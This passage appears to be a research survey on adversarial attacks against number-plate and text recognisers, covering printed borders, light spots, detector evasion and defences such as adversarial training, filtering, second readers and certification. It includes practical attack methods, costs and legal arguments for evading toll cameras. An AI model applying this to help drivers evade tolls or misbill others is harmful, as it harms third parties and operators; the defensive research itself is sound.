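Number plates reflect light back towards its source. Under a flash, the plate becomes very bright while everything around it stays fairly dark, so the characters stand out and a pattern next to them may not. Two inks that look different to a person can look the same in infrared, so a coloured pattern may lose its contrast under an infrared camera. Kalidasu and Ganapathy name reflective plates and infrared cameras as limitations that future work should address.

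The usual answer to changing views is to optimise the attack over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker writes a set of operations v that imitate a new distance, angle or brightness, and looks for the altered image x′ that solves

minimise E[ L( f( v(x′) ), t′ ) ] over x′

As before, f is the reader, t′ is the wrong text the attacker wants, and L is the loss. E is the average over randomly chosen views v. In each round, the attacker applies a few random views to the current image, computes the gradient for each, and updates the image using the average gradient.

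For example, using invented numbers, suppose the true character leads a false one by 4 points in every view. One pattern lowers the lead by 9 points from straight behind, but by only 1 point from the side or from farther away. Another lowers it by 5 points in all three views. An attack computed on a single picture taken from behind would produce the first pattern, which fails in the other two views. Averaging over all three views would produce the second, which works in each of them.

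The method prepares the attack only for conditions the attacker has simulated. It also tends to need larger, more visible changes, because fine details that help in one view don't help in others.

Simulated views can also help an attacker who sees only the model's final answer. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, count the share of simulated views in which the attack works. If a small change to the pattern raises this share from 62 views in 100 to 65, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though each answer is only right or wrong. This avoids the problem of stepwise feedback but takes many queries. On traffic signs, it took an average of about 126,000 to find a pattern that worked in 77.8% of simulated views. When the pattern had to survive few or no changes of view, an average of 566 queries was enough in most cases.

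Feng and colleagues also put their patterns on real objects as stickers and took 420 test photographs. One attack, meant to make the model report a 30 km/h speed limit, succeeded in 201 of 210 photographs. But the model only had to choose one label from a fixed list of traffic signs, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a whole plate number.

### Plates that the detector misses

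An attacker who only wants to avoid a toll can target the detector, which finds the plate, instead of the recogniser. If the detector misses the plate, the system has no characters to read.

Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, attacked a plate detector they had trained themselves, so they had its weights. They altered only the plate's area in 20 photographs of cars. The detector missed all 20 plates when they computed the changes for the image file alone.

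To prepare the attack for printing, the researchers optimised it over simulated angles, distances, brightness and blur. Before printing, it fooled the detector on 19 of the 20 image files. When they printed those 19 altered pictures, laid them flat on a table and photographed them with a phone, the detector missed 57.9% of the plates. Another version added a neural network trained to imitate the effects of printing and scanning. It also worked on 19 files, and after printing the detector missed 73.7% of the plates.

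Those percentages correspond to 11 and 14 plates out of 19, a difference of only three. The version with the print simulation was also allowed to change each pixel three times as much, and the average squared change it made was about 40% larger, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger perturbation. Purnekar and colleagues don't say how many unaltered plates the detector found after printing, so we can't tell how much harm the printing did by itself. They printed the whole picture instead of mounting a plate on a car, and describe this as a simplified stand-in for a real plate.

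In a follow-up, Purnekar (2026) attacked a detector of the same design, using printed Italian plates mounted on vehicles. The attack left the characters unchanged so that people could still read the number. It worked on every image file, but on only 63.15% of the mounted plates when it could change colours and 65% when it could change only brightness. These rates would fit 12 of 19 plates and 13 of 20. If so, they don't show that either version fools the detector better. The brightness-only version looked more natural, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 22 decibels compared with 15.6.

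As with a misread plate, a missed one helps a driver avoid a toll only if nobody looks at the picture.

### Light spots on a parked car

*RoLMA* (2019) describes how to change a plate's appearance without touching its surface, by casting spots of light on it with small lamps. A computer search chose the colour, position, size and brightness of each spot. The researchers attacked HyperLPR with full knowledge of its weights and simulated changes in brightness, distance and angle during the search.

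The researchers first drew the spots on 2,000 image files, half of them photographs and half computer-generated plates. The targeted attack succeeded on 89.15% of the files and the untargeted one on 97.3%. Each targeted attack had to change only one character into another chosen character, so these results don't show that the spots could produce an entirely different plate number. The photographs were easier to attack than the generated plates, with targeted success rates of 92.6% and 85.7% respectively. They attribute this to blur in the photographs, which lowers HyperLPR's confidence in the true characters even before the attack.

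Spots of light placed at random on the same 2,000 files had very little effect. HyperLPR still read 96.95% of the files correctly, and only 1.9% counted as successful attacks. The position and colour of the spots therefore matter far more than the presence of light on the plate.

For the physical test, the researchers fitted lamps to a parked car and adjusted them until the lit plate matched the computed picture, which took about three minutes. They filmed the plate from two to three metres away, from behind, from up to 30 degrees to either side and from above. HyperLPR misread 843 of 922 frames, or 91.43%.

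The 922 frames came from two one-minute videos of one car, so they are much less informative than 922 separate trials. The researchers also discarded 678 blurred frames, about 42% of the total. Blurred frames would be common with a moving car, and the test doesn't show how the lights would affect them.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy list the 91.4% as a rate of physical impersonation. *RoLMA* did try to make the plate read as a particular false number, and its six sample frames of the lit plate all produced the same wrong character. But the paper describes the 843 frames only as misread, so the share read as the chosen number could be lower than 91.4%.

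The researchers also showed altered plates to 101 people in an online survey and report that 93.56% could read the number. Most of those who noticed the spots attributed them to the car's own plate light or another ordinary source. The survey used computer-generated pictures, so it doesn't show whether a police officer behind the car would find the lamps suspicious.

### A printed border around the plate

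Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested a printed border over a wider range of distances and lighting conditions. They adapted the idea from an earlier attack on plate detection, whose only physical test was one picture taken in ideal conditions. They designed their border for one car, one plate and one open-source reader, fast-alpr, whose weights they had, and computed the pattern using 240 photographs of the car.

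The border is designed to lower the detector's confidence that it has found a plate. If the detector still finds the plate, the border should make it draw too large a box, so that the crop includes the pattern, which can then cause recognition errors. Kalidasu and Ganapathy made one version for disruption and another for impersonation.

They photographed the car from up to about 15 metres behind and 6 metres to either side, in full sun, at dusk, under dim street lighting and at night with a flash. They also used a drone to take pictures from different heights in full sun. For comparison, they photographed the same car without a border and added the borders digitally.

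| Change caused by the border | Disruption version | Impersonation version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reads, printed border | down 49.2% | down 39.8% |
| Correct reads, border inserted by computer | down 72.5% | down 56.7% |
| Chosen false plate, printed border | not applicable | 13.8% of images |
| Chosen false plate, border inserted by computer | not applicable | 15.9% of images |
| Detector's confidence, printed border | down 17.8% | down 3.2% |

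The falls are relative to the same reader's results without a border. The printed disruption border worked best in full sun, where correct reads fell by 60%. Printing made disruption much less effective, but impersonation only slightly less so. However, the two sets of pictures differ, because only the printed tests included the drone photographs.

Impersonation was unreliable. The chosen number differed from the true one by two characters, and fast-alpr returned it in about one image in seven. The best result was 17.8%, at dusk. With the impersonation border in place, fast-alpr still returned the true number about 60% as often as it did without a border, so a driver trying to send toll bills to someone else would often still have been billed.

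The attack required little expertise and cost less than $100, not counting the evaluation. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code and suggested the two methods that Kalidasu and Ganapathy present as their main technical contributions. The main remaining obstacle for an attacker is getting the weights of the number-plate reader in use.

#### Why the border helped the reader at night

With a camera flash at night, the disruption border improved plate reading instead of hindering it. Correct reads rose by 35%, failed detections fell by 44.3% and misreads fell by 22%.

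Kalidasu and Ganapathy attribute this to the border also being optimised to make the detector draw a box around it, since a box around the border also contains the plate. Without a border, fast-alpr probably struggled mainly to locate the plate in the flash photographs. Once it had a location, it could read the number easily because the reflective plate stood out sharply against the dark. They think the effect was weaker with the impersonation border because that border was much worse at lowering the detector's confidence in general.

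They call the result a partial success because the border attracted the detector, and they expect that a redesigned version could mislead the reader under flash too, though they didn't test one. The border they tested would have been a disadvantage to a driver because it made the car easier to identify. The flash photographs are probably the best guide to how the border would perform with a roadside camera that lights plates with its own lamp.

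#### Which parts of the method mattered

Kalidasu and Ganapathy then removed two parts of their method to see what each contributed (an ablation), using borders inserted by computer. One part simulated perspective by placing the border in each training picture at the same angle as the plate. The other penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which made the shapes smoother and larger.

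Without the perspective simulation, correct reads rose by 107% compared with the full method, and successful impersonations fell by 70.4%. Without the smoothness penalty, correct reads rose by 98.7% and impersonation almost stopped working. The full method had left only 27.5% of the usual correct reads, so these increases brought them to around 55%. Even the weakened borders therefore prevented more than 40% of the reads that would otherwise have been correct.

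Removing both the smoothness penalty and the simulated perspective gave about the same impersonation result as removing the penalty alone, and slightly better disruption, probably because the two depend on each other. Simulated perspective makes the problem harder, and without the penalty the optimisation fits the few training pictures too closely. Kalidasu and Ganapathy believe that the penalty pushes the optimisation away from fine, high-contrast noise and towards shapes that the recogniser treats as parts of real characters. This fits the appearance of the finished borders, but they didn't examine the recogniser's internal features to confirm it.

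The border's effect hardly depended on the viewing angle. It depended more on distance, but fast-alpr also gets worse with distance when there is no border. The attack also worked to some extent on a larger version of the same detector. In direct comparisons, the disruption border lowered the smaller version's confidence by 20.5% and the larger one's by 14.2%. The two detectors belong to the same family, so this is little evidence that the border would work on an unrelated reader.

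### Moving cars and repeated photographs

The cars in *RoLMA* and in Kalidasu and Ganapathy's evaluation were stationary. A camera above a motorway photographs moving plates, often in poor light. Blur might weaken a printed pattern, but it also makes the characters harder to read, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

A system that photographs each car several times gives the attack more chances to fail. Suppose a reader normally gets 80% of pictures right and a border lowers this by 60%, to 32%. If the system takes five pictures and the errors are independent, at least one reading will be correct about 85% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because all five pictures show the same border in the same light, so their errors will be related. The system also has to work out which reading is correct, but getting three different numbers for one car within a second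 is an obvious reason to have a person check.

To impersonate another car, an attacker must also make the false number appear more consistently than the true one, or the system may discard it as an error. The printed border succeeded in only 13.8% of images, far too few for this.

### Commercial readers

Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose not to test commercial systems or release their code, to avoid enabling real harm. They don't claim that their borders would work on other plates, vehicles or readers. Evidence on commercial readers has to come from other sources, and there is much less of it.

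Gu and colleagues submitted one plate and six altered versions of it to Baidu's commercial plate reader. It read the original correctly, misread five of the altered versions and couldn't identify the sixth. None of its answers was the false number that the targeted attack was designed to produce. One of the misread versions had been altered only with random noise, so the errors may show a general sensitivity to noise rather than the transfer of a computed attack, and one plate is too few to tell which.

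Some evidence also comes from a physical attack. Purnekar and colleagues report that Yang and others made metal objects that interfered with plate detection, and that the attack carried over to several detectors and commercial platforms under varying physical conditions.

The most recent test used digital number plates, which show the number on an electronic display like that of an e-book reader. In *CIAplates*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2026) report successful attacks on two plate readers, OpenALPR and Plate Recognizer, and on Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model. They tested the attack on physical plates, on a test bed and in real-world conditions, and changed less than 6.2% of the plate's area. They conclude that attacks on the road are plausible, which is a weaker claim than saying they would work reliably in traffic. They also say practical countermeasures exist.

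Such an attack requires control over the display. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Digital License Plates* (2024) reports that Josep Rodriguez, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, found a way to replace the software on digital plates from Reviver, the leading US supplier, so that they could show any characters or image. Reviver had sold 65,000 plates.

Someone who can do that can avoid a toll without an adversarial example by displaying another car's number, which will fool people as well as machines. But with an adversarial pattern, a police officer who looks at the plate still sees the right number. The driver can also switch the pattern on near a camera and then off, leaving no printed border or altered plate as evidence. The attack only works on digital plates, which are still rare.

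### The law on altered plates

Most physical attacks on plate readers would probably be illegal in many places because they change or cover the plate. *RoLMA* used light partly for this reason, arguing that removable light probably doesn't break the law if people can still read the number. But Kalidasu and Ganapathy point out that Texas explicitly forbids illuminated devices that interfere with a plate's readability. They think stickers and artificial dirt on the plate may also be illegal there. Dirt is harder to police, because an officer can't easily tell a deliberately placed spot from ordinary mud.

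Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal in Texas. Because it sits behind the plate and leaves the whole plate visible, they say it is neither a covering nor an attached sticker or insignia under section 504.945 of the Texas Transportation Code. They cite *United States v. Granado*, which held that a plate frame is not an insignia. They also cite *United States v. Trevino* and *State of Texas v. Johnson*, which held that a frame can be illegal if it covers any of the plate's text.

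This is their own argument, not a court's decision about such a border. The rulings, as they describe them, concern frames and the text that a frame covers. A court might rule differently on a border meant to make a camera system fail. Even if the border is legal, a driver who uses it to avoid tolls or send bills to someone else could still be prosecuted for doing so.

The argument also may not work in other states. Florida toughened its law on altered and obscured plates in 2025. Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes covers material on or around a plate that interferes with the plate's legibility, its detectability or the ability to record its details. A border designed to stop a detector from finding the plate could fall under that wording even if it leaves every character visible.

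## Which defences help, and against which attackers?

Most defences tested on text readers work much better against an attacker who doesn't know about them than against an adaptive attacker, who takes them into account. Checks on the output, such as a second text reader or a person who looks at the picture, depend less on secrecy, but few studies have measured how well they work under attack.

Switching to a more accurate text-recognition system is not a reliable defence. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) compared 18 commercial and open systems on images degraded in five ways, at three levels of severity. Systems that were more accurate on clean images weren't necessarily more robust, and performance fell much more on charts and tables than on ordinary document pages. The degradation wasn't designed to mislead any particular model, so the test doesn't measure resistance to attacks, but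 it gives no reason to expect that higher accuracy on clean pages would protect against them.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches a model to read attacked images correctly. In its standard form, it is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max L( f_θ(x + δ), t ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

θ stands for the model's weights, δ is the change to the image, and E is the average over the training images. The inner search looks for the δ within the budget ε that most increases the loss for the correct text t. The outer search adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that worst-case image. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on each batch of images, updates the weights once, and then attacks the updated model. With ten attack steps per batch, training needs about eleven gradient computations per update instead of one.

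A model needs to be attacked again after each update, because it can learn to read one set of attacked images and still fail on new ones. When Shrestha and colleagues added images with geometric masks to their training set of Nepalese number-plate characters, accuracy on masked characters rose from about 25% to 99.7%. But when they reran the attack on the retrained classifier, it still succeeded 22% to 63% of the time. Those rates better indicate what a driver could do after studying the upgraded reader. The 99.7% may also be too high, because the masked test images came from the same characters as the training images.

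Adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of change used in training. A recognition model trained on faint noise hasn't learned to handle a strip of tape or a printed border. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest adding attacked images to the training data as a defence against spots that imitate dirt, but they didn't test this.

The method can also help with ordinary noise. *BusiNet* (2022) describes a text detector for business documents, trained on PGD images with an L2 limit to help it cope with unfamiliar noise and image damage. The paper correctly argues that a model that resists every attack up to a certain size must also resist any other change of that size, but training against PGD doesn't guarantee resistance to every attack.

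### Cleaning the image before reading it

Many defences leave the reader alone and change the image it receives. Each cleaning step removes some kinds of change and lets others through:

| Step | What it removes | What it can cost | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Very small changes and some fine noise | Sharp edges on small type | Larger, smoother changes |
| Resizing | Patterns that depend on exact pixel positions | Thin strokes and decimal points | Patterns prepared for several sizes |
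| Median filter | Isolated specks | Strokes one pixel wide | Weak changes over many pixels, or large spots |
| Binarisation (conversion to black and white) | Faint changes to white paper or solid ink | Pale print and text on a shaded background | Flipped pixels on the edges of strokes |
| Rebuilding the image with a neural network | Noise unlike the network's training images | Unusual lettering | Changes computed with that network in mind |

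A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the 3 × 3 square around it. A single black pixel on white paper disappears because the other eight pixels are white. But a vertical stroke one pixel wide fills only three of the nine, so the filter deletes it too. The filter therefore suits the large characters on a number plate better than small print.

Shen, in *Defense Technology of License Plate Recognition System*, applied this filter to plates before HyperLPR read them. Shen also penalised large weights during training, to make the reader less sensitive to small pixel changes. Together, these measures raised accuracy from 22% to 68% on plates attacked with PGD, and from 77% to 82% on clean plates. Shen doesn't report the effect of each measure separately. The undefended reader was also doing badly even on clean plates, since Shen gives HyperLPR's usual accuracy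 as 95% to 97%.

The filter also serves as an alarm. Shen compares the reader's output before and after filtering:

D = Σₙ ‖p₁[n] − p₂[n]‖ + 0.5 · (number of characters that changed)

For the character in position n, p₁[n] and p₂[n] are the reader's lists of probabilities before and after filtering. If D is above a threshold, the system treats the plate as attacked and returns the filtered reading; otherwise, it returns the original. This check detected 69% of the attacks and was 73% accurate. If half of the test images were attacked, it also flagged about a quarter of the clean plates. These false alarms do little harm when the system only switches to the filtered reading, but there would be far too many to send to a person.

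Shen's attack didn't take the filter into account. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that produces the same wrong text before and after filtering, which would keep D low.

Vizcarra, Alhamed and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning adversarial attacks and defenses on license plate recognition system*, propose denoising and in-painting because both can be added to existing plate readers without much extra computing. In-painting erases a suspicious area and fills it using the surrounding pixels. This can remove a spot from the background, but it is riskier if the spot covers part of a character. If the filling removes the middle bar of an 8, the system will misread it as a 0.

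Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest two defences but tested neither. One is to compress the image and then sharpen it, and the other is to limit the size of the signals inside the network. The limit is based on research suggesting that adversarial patches work by producing very large internal signals that drown out the real text. They expect the limit to stop simple attacks like theirs, but it might be less effective than they hope if their best borders work by imitating parts of real characters, as they believe.

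### A cleaning network for text

In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) built a cleaning step for OCR around an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They trained it only on clean images, hoping it would keep the text and remove the noise.

An ordinary autoencoder can still reproduce some of the noise, so they added a second training goal based on topology, the study of properties such as connections and holes that survive stretching. Training treats each image in a batch as a point and joins any two points that lie within a certain distance of each other. As this distance grows, separate groups of points merge, and the method records the distances at which they do. The network is penalised if these distances differ between the original images and their compressed versions:

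loss = reconstruction error + λ · topological difference

The constant λ sets the weight of the second goal. Kumar and colleagues argue that attacks disturb local pixel patterns but leave the overall structure intact. They mention the strokes and loops of letters, but the formula compares how whole images in a batch are arranged, so it doesn't directly require an 8 to keep its two holes.

They tested the cleaning step on five recognisers against FAWA, the attack that hides its changes in a watermark:

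| Recogniser | Attack success without cleaning | With cleaning | Characters read correctly without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 79% | 48% | 71% |
| Rosetta | 100% | 44% | 70% | 86% |
| STAR-Net | 99% | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| RARE | 100% | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| TRBA | 100% | 61% | 47% | 80% |

In the best case, Rosetta, the attack still produced the chosen text 44% of the time. If errors were independent, a model that read 86% of characters correctly would read only about 40% of six-letter words correctly.

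Cleaning whole words didn't work, so Kumar and colleagues cut each word into letters, cleaned them separately and put them back together. This reintroduces the cutting step that modern recognisers avoid, and could fail on joined handwriting or touching letters. They report that accuracy on unattacked single characters stayed at about 98% for MNIST and 94% for EMNIST after cleaning, but they give no such figure for words.

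### When the attacker knows about the cleaning

An adaptive attacker includes the cleaning step in the optimisation. If g is the cleaning step, f the reader and t′ the chosen text, the problem becomes

minimise L( f( g(x′) ), t′ ) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker now looks for a change that still works after cleaning. If the cleaning step g is smooth, as resizing and blurring usually are, the attacker can compute gradients through it as usual. JPEG rounding and binarisation have no useful gradients, so the attacker runs the real step to get the reader's output but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence changes the image at random, the attacker can average over many random versions, the same method used to make a printed pattern work from different views. Kumar and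 colleagues cite three published defences whose accuracy fell to nearly 0% under such averaging.

An attacker can also avoid using gradients, which Sun and colleagues describe as the standard way to expose a defence that merely hides them.

Kumar and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on their own defence, but only for single characters. The table shows the success rates:

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, cleaned | EMNIST, no defence | EMNIST, cleaned |
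|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over random versions | 99% | 9% | 98% | 28% |
| Averaging and BPDA | 100% | 37% | 99% | 44% |
| BPDA alone | 100% | 81% | 95% | 84% |

An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the relevant rates are 81% and 84%, not the low rates for averaging that the paper presents as a sign of real robustness. The autoencoder is a neural network, so an attacker with its weights could also compute gradients through it directly and might do even better.

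A cleaning step can hinder attackers even when they get past it. Binarisation forces them to make more visible changes. Resizing made the watermark attack on Qwen2.5-VL less successful, and preparing the attack for several page sizes recovered only part of that loss. Cleaning therefore helps most against someone who can't test the complete system, such as a driver who never sees the plate reader's output. It helps less against a customer of an online service, because every answer they receive already reflects the cleaning.

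### Checking whether the text makes sense

A dictionary or language model can repair an ordinary misreading, but it can also complete an attack by turning a damaged word into a plausible wrong one. Suppose the page contains the word "hire" and the altered image makes the recogniser return "fhre". A spelling checker that chooses the nearest word will return "fire", which is one edit away, rather than "hire", which is two. If the attacker instead makes the recogniser return a valid word, the dictionary won't catch the error.

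Rules about content are more useful for numbers. Software can check that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, so an attacker who changes one amount has to change another to match. The check digits on passports catch any single wrong digit in the number they cover, but a random wrong number has about a one in ten chance of matching its check digit.

Number-plate software can look up its reading in a vehicle register. If the plate isn't registered, or the registered make and colour don't match the vehicle in the picture, a person can check the picture. This makes it harder to bill a random stranger, but an attacker can look for a similar car. For a six-character plate of letters and digits, 18,375 other strings differ in exactly two positions. If one in ten of these is registered and one car in a hundred has the right make and colour, about 18 would pass. An attacker would need access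 to the register to find one, or would have to come across it by chance on the street.

When the system misses a plate, there is no text to look up, so the operator has to count vehicles another way, such as with a sensor in the road, and check the pictures of any vehicle without a reading.

For models that generate text for a whole page, Sun and colleagues propose recording the length of the output, how often it is empty and how often it repeats a four-word sequence. These measures would catch a failure like DeepSeek-OCR's repetition loop but not a single changed digit. Sun and colleagues leave tests of three other defences for future work: adversarial training, random changes to the input and consistency checks on the output.

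### Second readers and extra pictures

The double reading of cheques is an example of a broader defence, which is to accept a text only if two readers agree on it. Its value depends on whether they fail on the same images. Suppose an attack makes each of two readers return the attacker's chosen text for 20% of altered images. If their failures are independent, both return that text for

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

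of the images. For another 32%, only one reader returns it, so the disagreement reveals a problem. But if both readers always fail on the same images, they agree on the wrong text 20% of the time, and the second reader adds no protection.

Two versions of the same model are likely to be closer to the 20% case than two models with different designs and training data. Even different models can fail together if they share an earlier step, such as a detector that crops the plate for both. If the detector misses the plate, neither model has anything to read.

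An adaptive attacker can add the losses of the two readers and look for one change that fools both:

minimise L( f₁(x′), t′ ) + L( f₂(x′), t′ ) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

This makes the two models' failures less independent, but the attacker needs access to both models or good substitutes for them. A change that fools both is also usually harder to find within the same budget.

The second reader creates extra work even when nobody attacks. If each reader gets 97% of ordinary plates right and their errors are independent, at least one will be wrong on nearly 6% of plates. At 100,000 cars a day and ten seconds per check, reviewing those plates would take more than 16 hours daily.

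Taking several pictures of the same plate can also expose an attack, particularly if the pictures differ in conditions that affect the attack. For example, a frame taken with a flash might defeat a printed border like Kalidasu and Ganapathy's, which failed under flash at night. Shen notes that real plate readers often work from video, while the median-filter defence was tested on single images.

### Human review

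Human review is a strong check when people can still read the altered image, whichever model the attacker used and however they searched for the change. But the reviewer has to look at the image itself, not just the extracted text, and preferably read it before seeing the machine's answer, which could influence their reading.

US police officers must confirm an alert before making an arrest, but this check can't find attacks that suppress alerts. To find those, an agency would also have to check a random sample of ordinary readings. If one plate in 10,000 were attacked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss every attack about 90% of the time, so sampling is better at revealing a widespread problem than at catching one driver.

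## Can it be proved that no small change alters the text?

Researchers can prove this, but so far only for small recognisers, cropped words and changes of one or two brightness steps out of 255. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers every change up to a stated size, including those no attack has tried.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a proof. *AIRRI* (2026) describes a way to make text readable to people but not to machines. In its tests, two black-box attacks hardly changed the output of EasyOCR and Tesseract at budgets of up to 16 steps. At 64 steps, one of them raised both programs' character error rates to about 50% on the attacked lines of one dataset. The results at 16 steps could mean that no change of that size fools these programs, or that the attacks failed to find one. The same doubt applies to the nine pages on which Sun and colleagues failed to fool DeepSeek-OCR.

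Testing every altered image is impossible, because a 20 × 100 pixel greyscale image of a word has about 10⁹⁵⁴ versions in which no pixel differs from the original by more than one grey level.

A certificate can help even if someone altered the image before the system received it. Suppose the system proves that no change within the budget would alter its reading of the received image. If the attacker stayed within that budget, the proof also covers the original image, so the system would read the same text from it. That text may still be wrong, because the system can misread a clean image and give the same wrong text for every image within the budget. An attacker who exceeds the budget may also produce a false reading that the system then certifies.

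### Exact and approximate proofs

Given enough time, a complete method either proves that the image is safe or establishes that a harmful change exists. The difficulty comes from units such as the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. If a perturbation could push a ReLU's input to either side of zero, the method may have to consider both cases. With 50 such units there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Complete verification is NP-complete even for a simple ReLU network, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also describes formal verification as exact but says it requires a lot of computation.

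An incomplete method saves time by replacing the network's possible outputs with a larger, simpler set. If every output in the larger set gives the right text, the image is safe. If some don't, the method can't determine whether a real perturbation could produce them or they exist only in the approximation. It should therefore never certify an unsafe image, though it may fail to certify a safe one.

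A guarantee that no small change alters the text depends on correct mathematics and correct code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports design and implementation faults in earlier certifiers that could invalidate their guarantees.

### Bounding one neuron

Shao and colleagues present STR-Cert as the first certification method for text recognition models. It is an incomplete method that extends DeepPoly, which gives each neuron a lowest and highest possible value and encloses its output between two straight lines.

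Take a ReLU whose input x can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. Its output h is 0 at x = −1 and 3 at x = 3, and the upper line joins these two points:

h ≤ 0.75x + 0.75

The lower line passes through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. DeepPoly chooses the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lines. Here that slope is 1, so h ≥ x. At x = 1 the true output is 1, and the lines allow anything from 1 to 1.5. If the input can't change sign, no approximation is needed, because the output is always 0 or always equal to x.

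The lines are useful because they record how the output depends on the input. Suppose that the correct character leads a rival by 2 + x − h. Using only the ranges, the worst case combines x = −1 with h = 3, which gives a lead of −2, although the two can't occur together. Substituting the upper line for h gives

2 + x − h ≥ 2 + x − (0.75x + 0.75) = 1.25 + 0.25x

This is at least 1 for every possible x, so the rival can't overtake the correct character.

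DeepPoly does the same for a whole network. It starts with the difference between two output scores and repeatedly replaces each neuron with its linear bound in terms of the previous layer, until only pixels remain. Then it inserts the worst pixel values the budget allows.

The approximation can also fail to certify a safe image. If the lead is 0.3 + h − 0.5x, its true minimum is 0.3. But the lower line allows h to be −1 when x is −1, which makes the calculated lead −0.2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and a larger budget makes them worse because it widens the range of every neuron.

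### Extending the method to text readers

Image classifiers don't usually straighten the picture first, so Shao and colleagues had to derive new bounds for that stage. Each pixel of the straightened image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. The weights depend on the positions of the marker points, which a perturbation can move, so both the pixel values and their weights are uncertain. Along one axis, a pixel's weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the sampling position moves one pixel away from it. If the position is known only to be within half a pixel of it, the weight must be between 0.5 and 1. STR-Cert bounds the weights above and below with straight lines and combines these with bounds on the pixel values.

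The first stage is easier for the vision transformer, ViTSTR. Cutting the image into patches and converting each patch into numbers amounts to a convolution, so DeepPoly can represent it exactly. The code for each patch's position is a constant, so it needs no approximation either.

The softmax function turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. Earlier bounds treated each share separately and ignored the total. Suppose three shares have these ranges:

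| Share | Separate bounds | Bounds using the total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Third | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The three shares must sum to 1. The first two add up to between 0.3 and 0.5, so the third is between 0.5 and 0.7. STR-Cert applies this rule to the share with the widest range. The refinement increased the proportion of certified images on every dataset for both ViTSTR and the attention model.

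The LSTM layers in the other two models multiply uncertain quantities together, so STR-Cert bounds the result with planes from an earlier method called Prover. Prover first fits the lower plane beneath a random sample of points on the true surface. The plane may still cut through the surface between those points, which would invalidate the proof, so Prover calculates the largest overlap and moves the plane down by that amount.

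### Checking every possible CTC reading

For ViTSTR and attention decoders, STR-Cert must prove that no label changes up to the end of the text. A CTC reader merges repeats and deletes blanks, so some label changes are harmless. But checking the slices one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a reader labels three slices 3, 3 and 8, which gives 38, and a perturbation might turn either of the first two labels into a blank:

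| Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 38 |
| blank | 3 | 8 | 38 |
| 3 | blank | 8 | 38 |
| blank | blank | 8 | 8 |

Changes that are harmless alone can together delete a digit, so STR-Cert lists the labels it can't rule out for each slice and decodes every combination. It certifies the image only if every combination gives the original text.

The method stops early if any slice has more than three possible labels, because at least one of them must then differ from the slice's original label and from both neighbouring labels, and substituting it would change the text. This rule limits 11 slices to 3¹¹ combinations, or about 177,000. Without it, there could be about 7 × 10¹⁷, since these models use 42 labels.

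In practice the search is usually much shorter. The LSTM's bounds get looser from slice to slice, so a later slice often has too many possible labels and the check ends there without a certificate. This doesn't prove that an attack exists.

### How many words could STR-Cert certify?

Shao and colleagues tested a CTC model, an attention model and ViTSTR on the first 200 images in each of six datasets that the model read correctly. At a budget of 0.001 they certified between 88% and 99.5% of the words, depending on the model and dataset. The table gives the percentages for larger budgets:

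| Dataset | CTC, 0.003 | CTC, 0.005 | Attention, 0.003 | Attention, 0.005 | ViTSTR, 0.003 | ViTSTR, 0.005 | ViTSTR, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K | 76.5 | 48.5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 24.0 |
| IC13 | 89.5 | 59.0 | 82.0 | 52.0 | 87.0 | 74.5 | 41.5 |
| IC15 | 56.5 | 18.0 | 35.0 | 11.0 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 11.5 |
| SVT | 68.0 | 34.0 | 42.5 | 19.0 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 29.5 |
| SVTP | 62.5 | 36.5 | 58.0 | 21.5 | 61.5 | 43.0 | 21.5 |
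| CUTE80 | 83.0 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 33.0 | 79.5 | 58.0 | 27.0 |
| Average | 72.7 | 39.5 | 59.8 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 25.8 |

ViTSTR has a clear advantage only at 0.005. At 0.003 the CTC model did about as well.

These percentages are lower limits on robustness, because some of the uncertified words may also be safe. Shao and colleagues don't report how many of the uncertified words an attack could change. A higher percentage for ViTSTR could therefore mean that the model is more robust, that its bounds are tighter, or both.

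Shao and colleagues favour the second explanation. An LSTM processes the slices in sequence, so each step adds depth to the calculation and loosens the bounds. The share of certified words fell sharply for the CTC and attention models once the text was longer than nine characters. The attention model, which has two LSTM layers, did poorly on words of 11 or more characters. ViTSTR predicts its characters in parallel, so longer words don't add depth.

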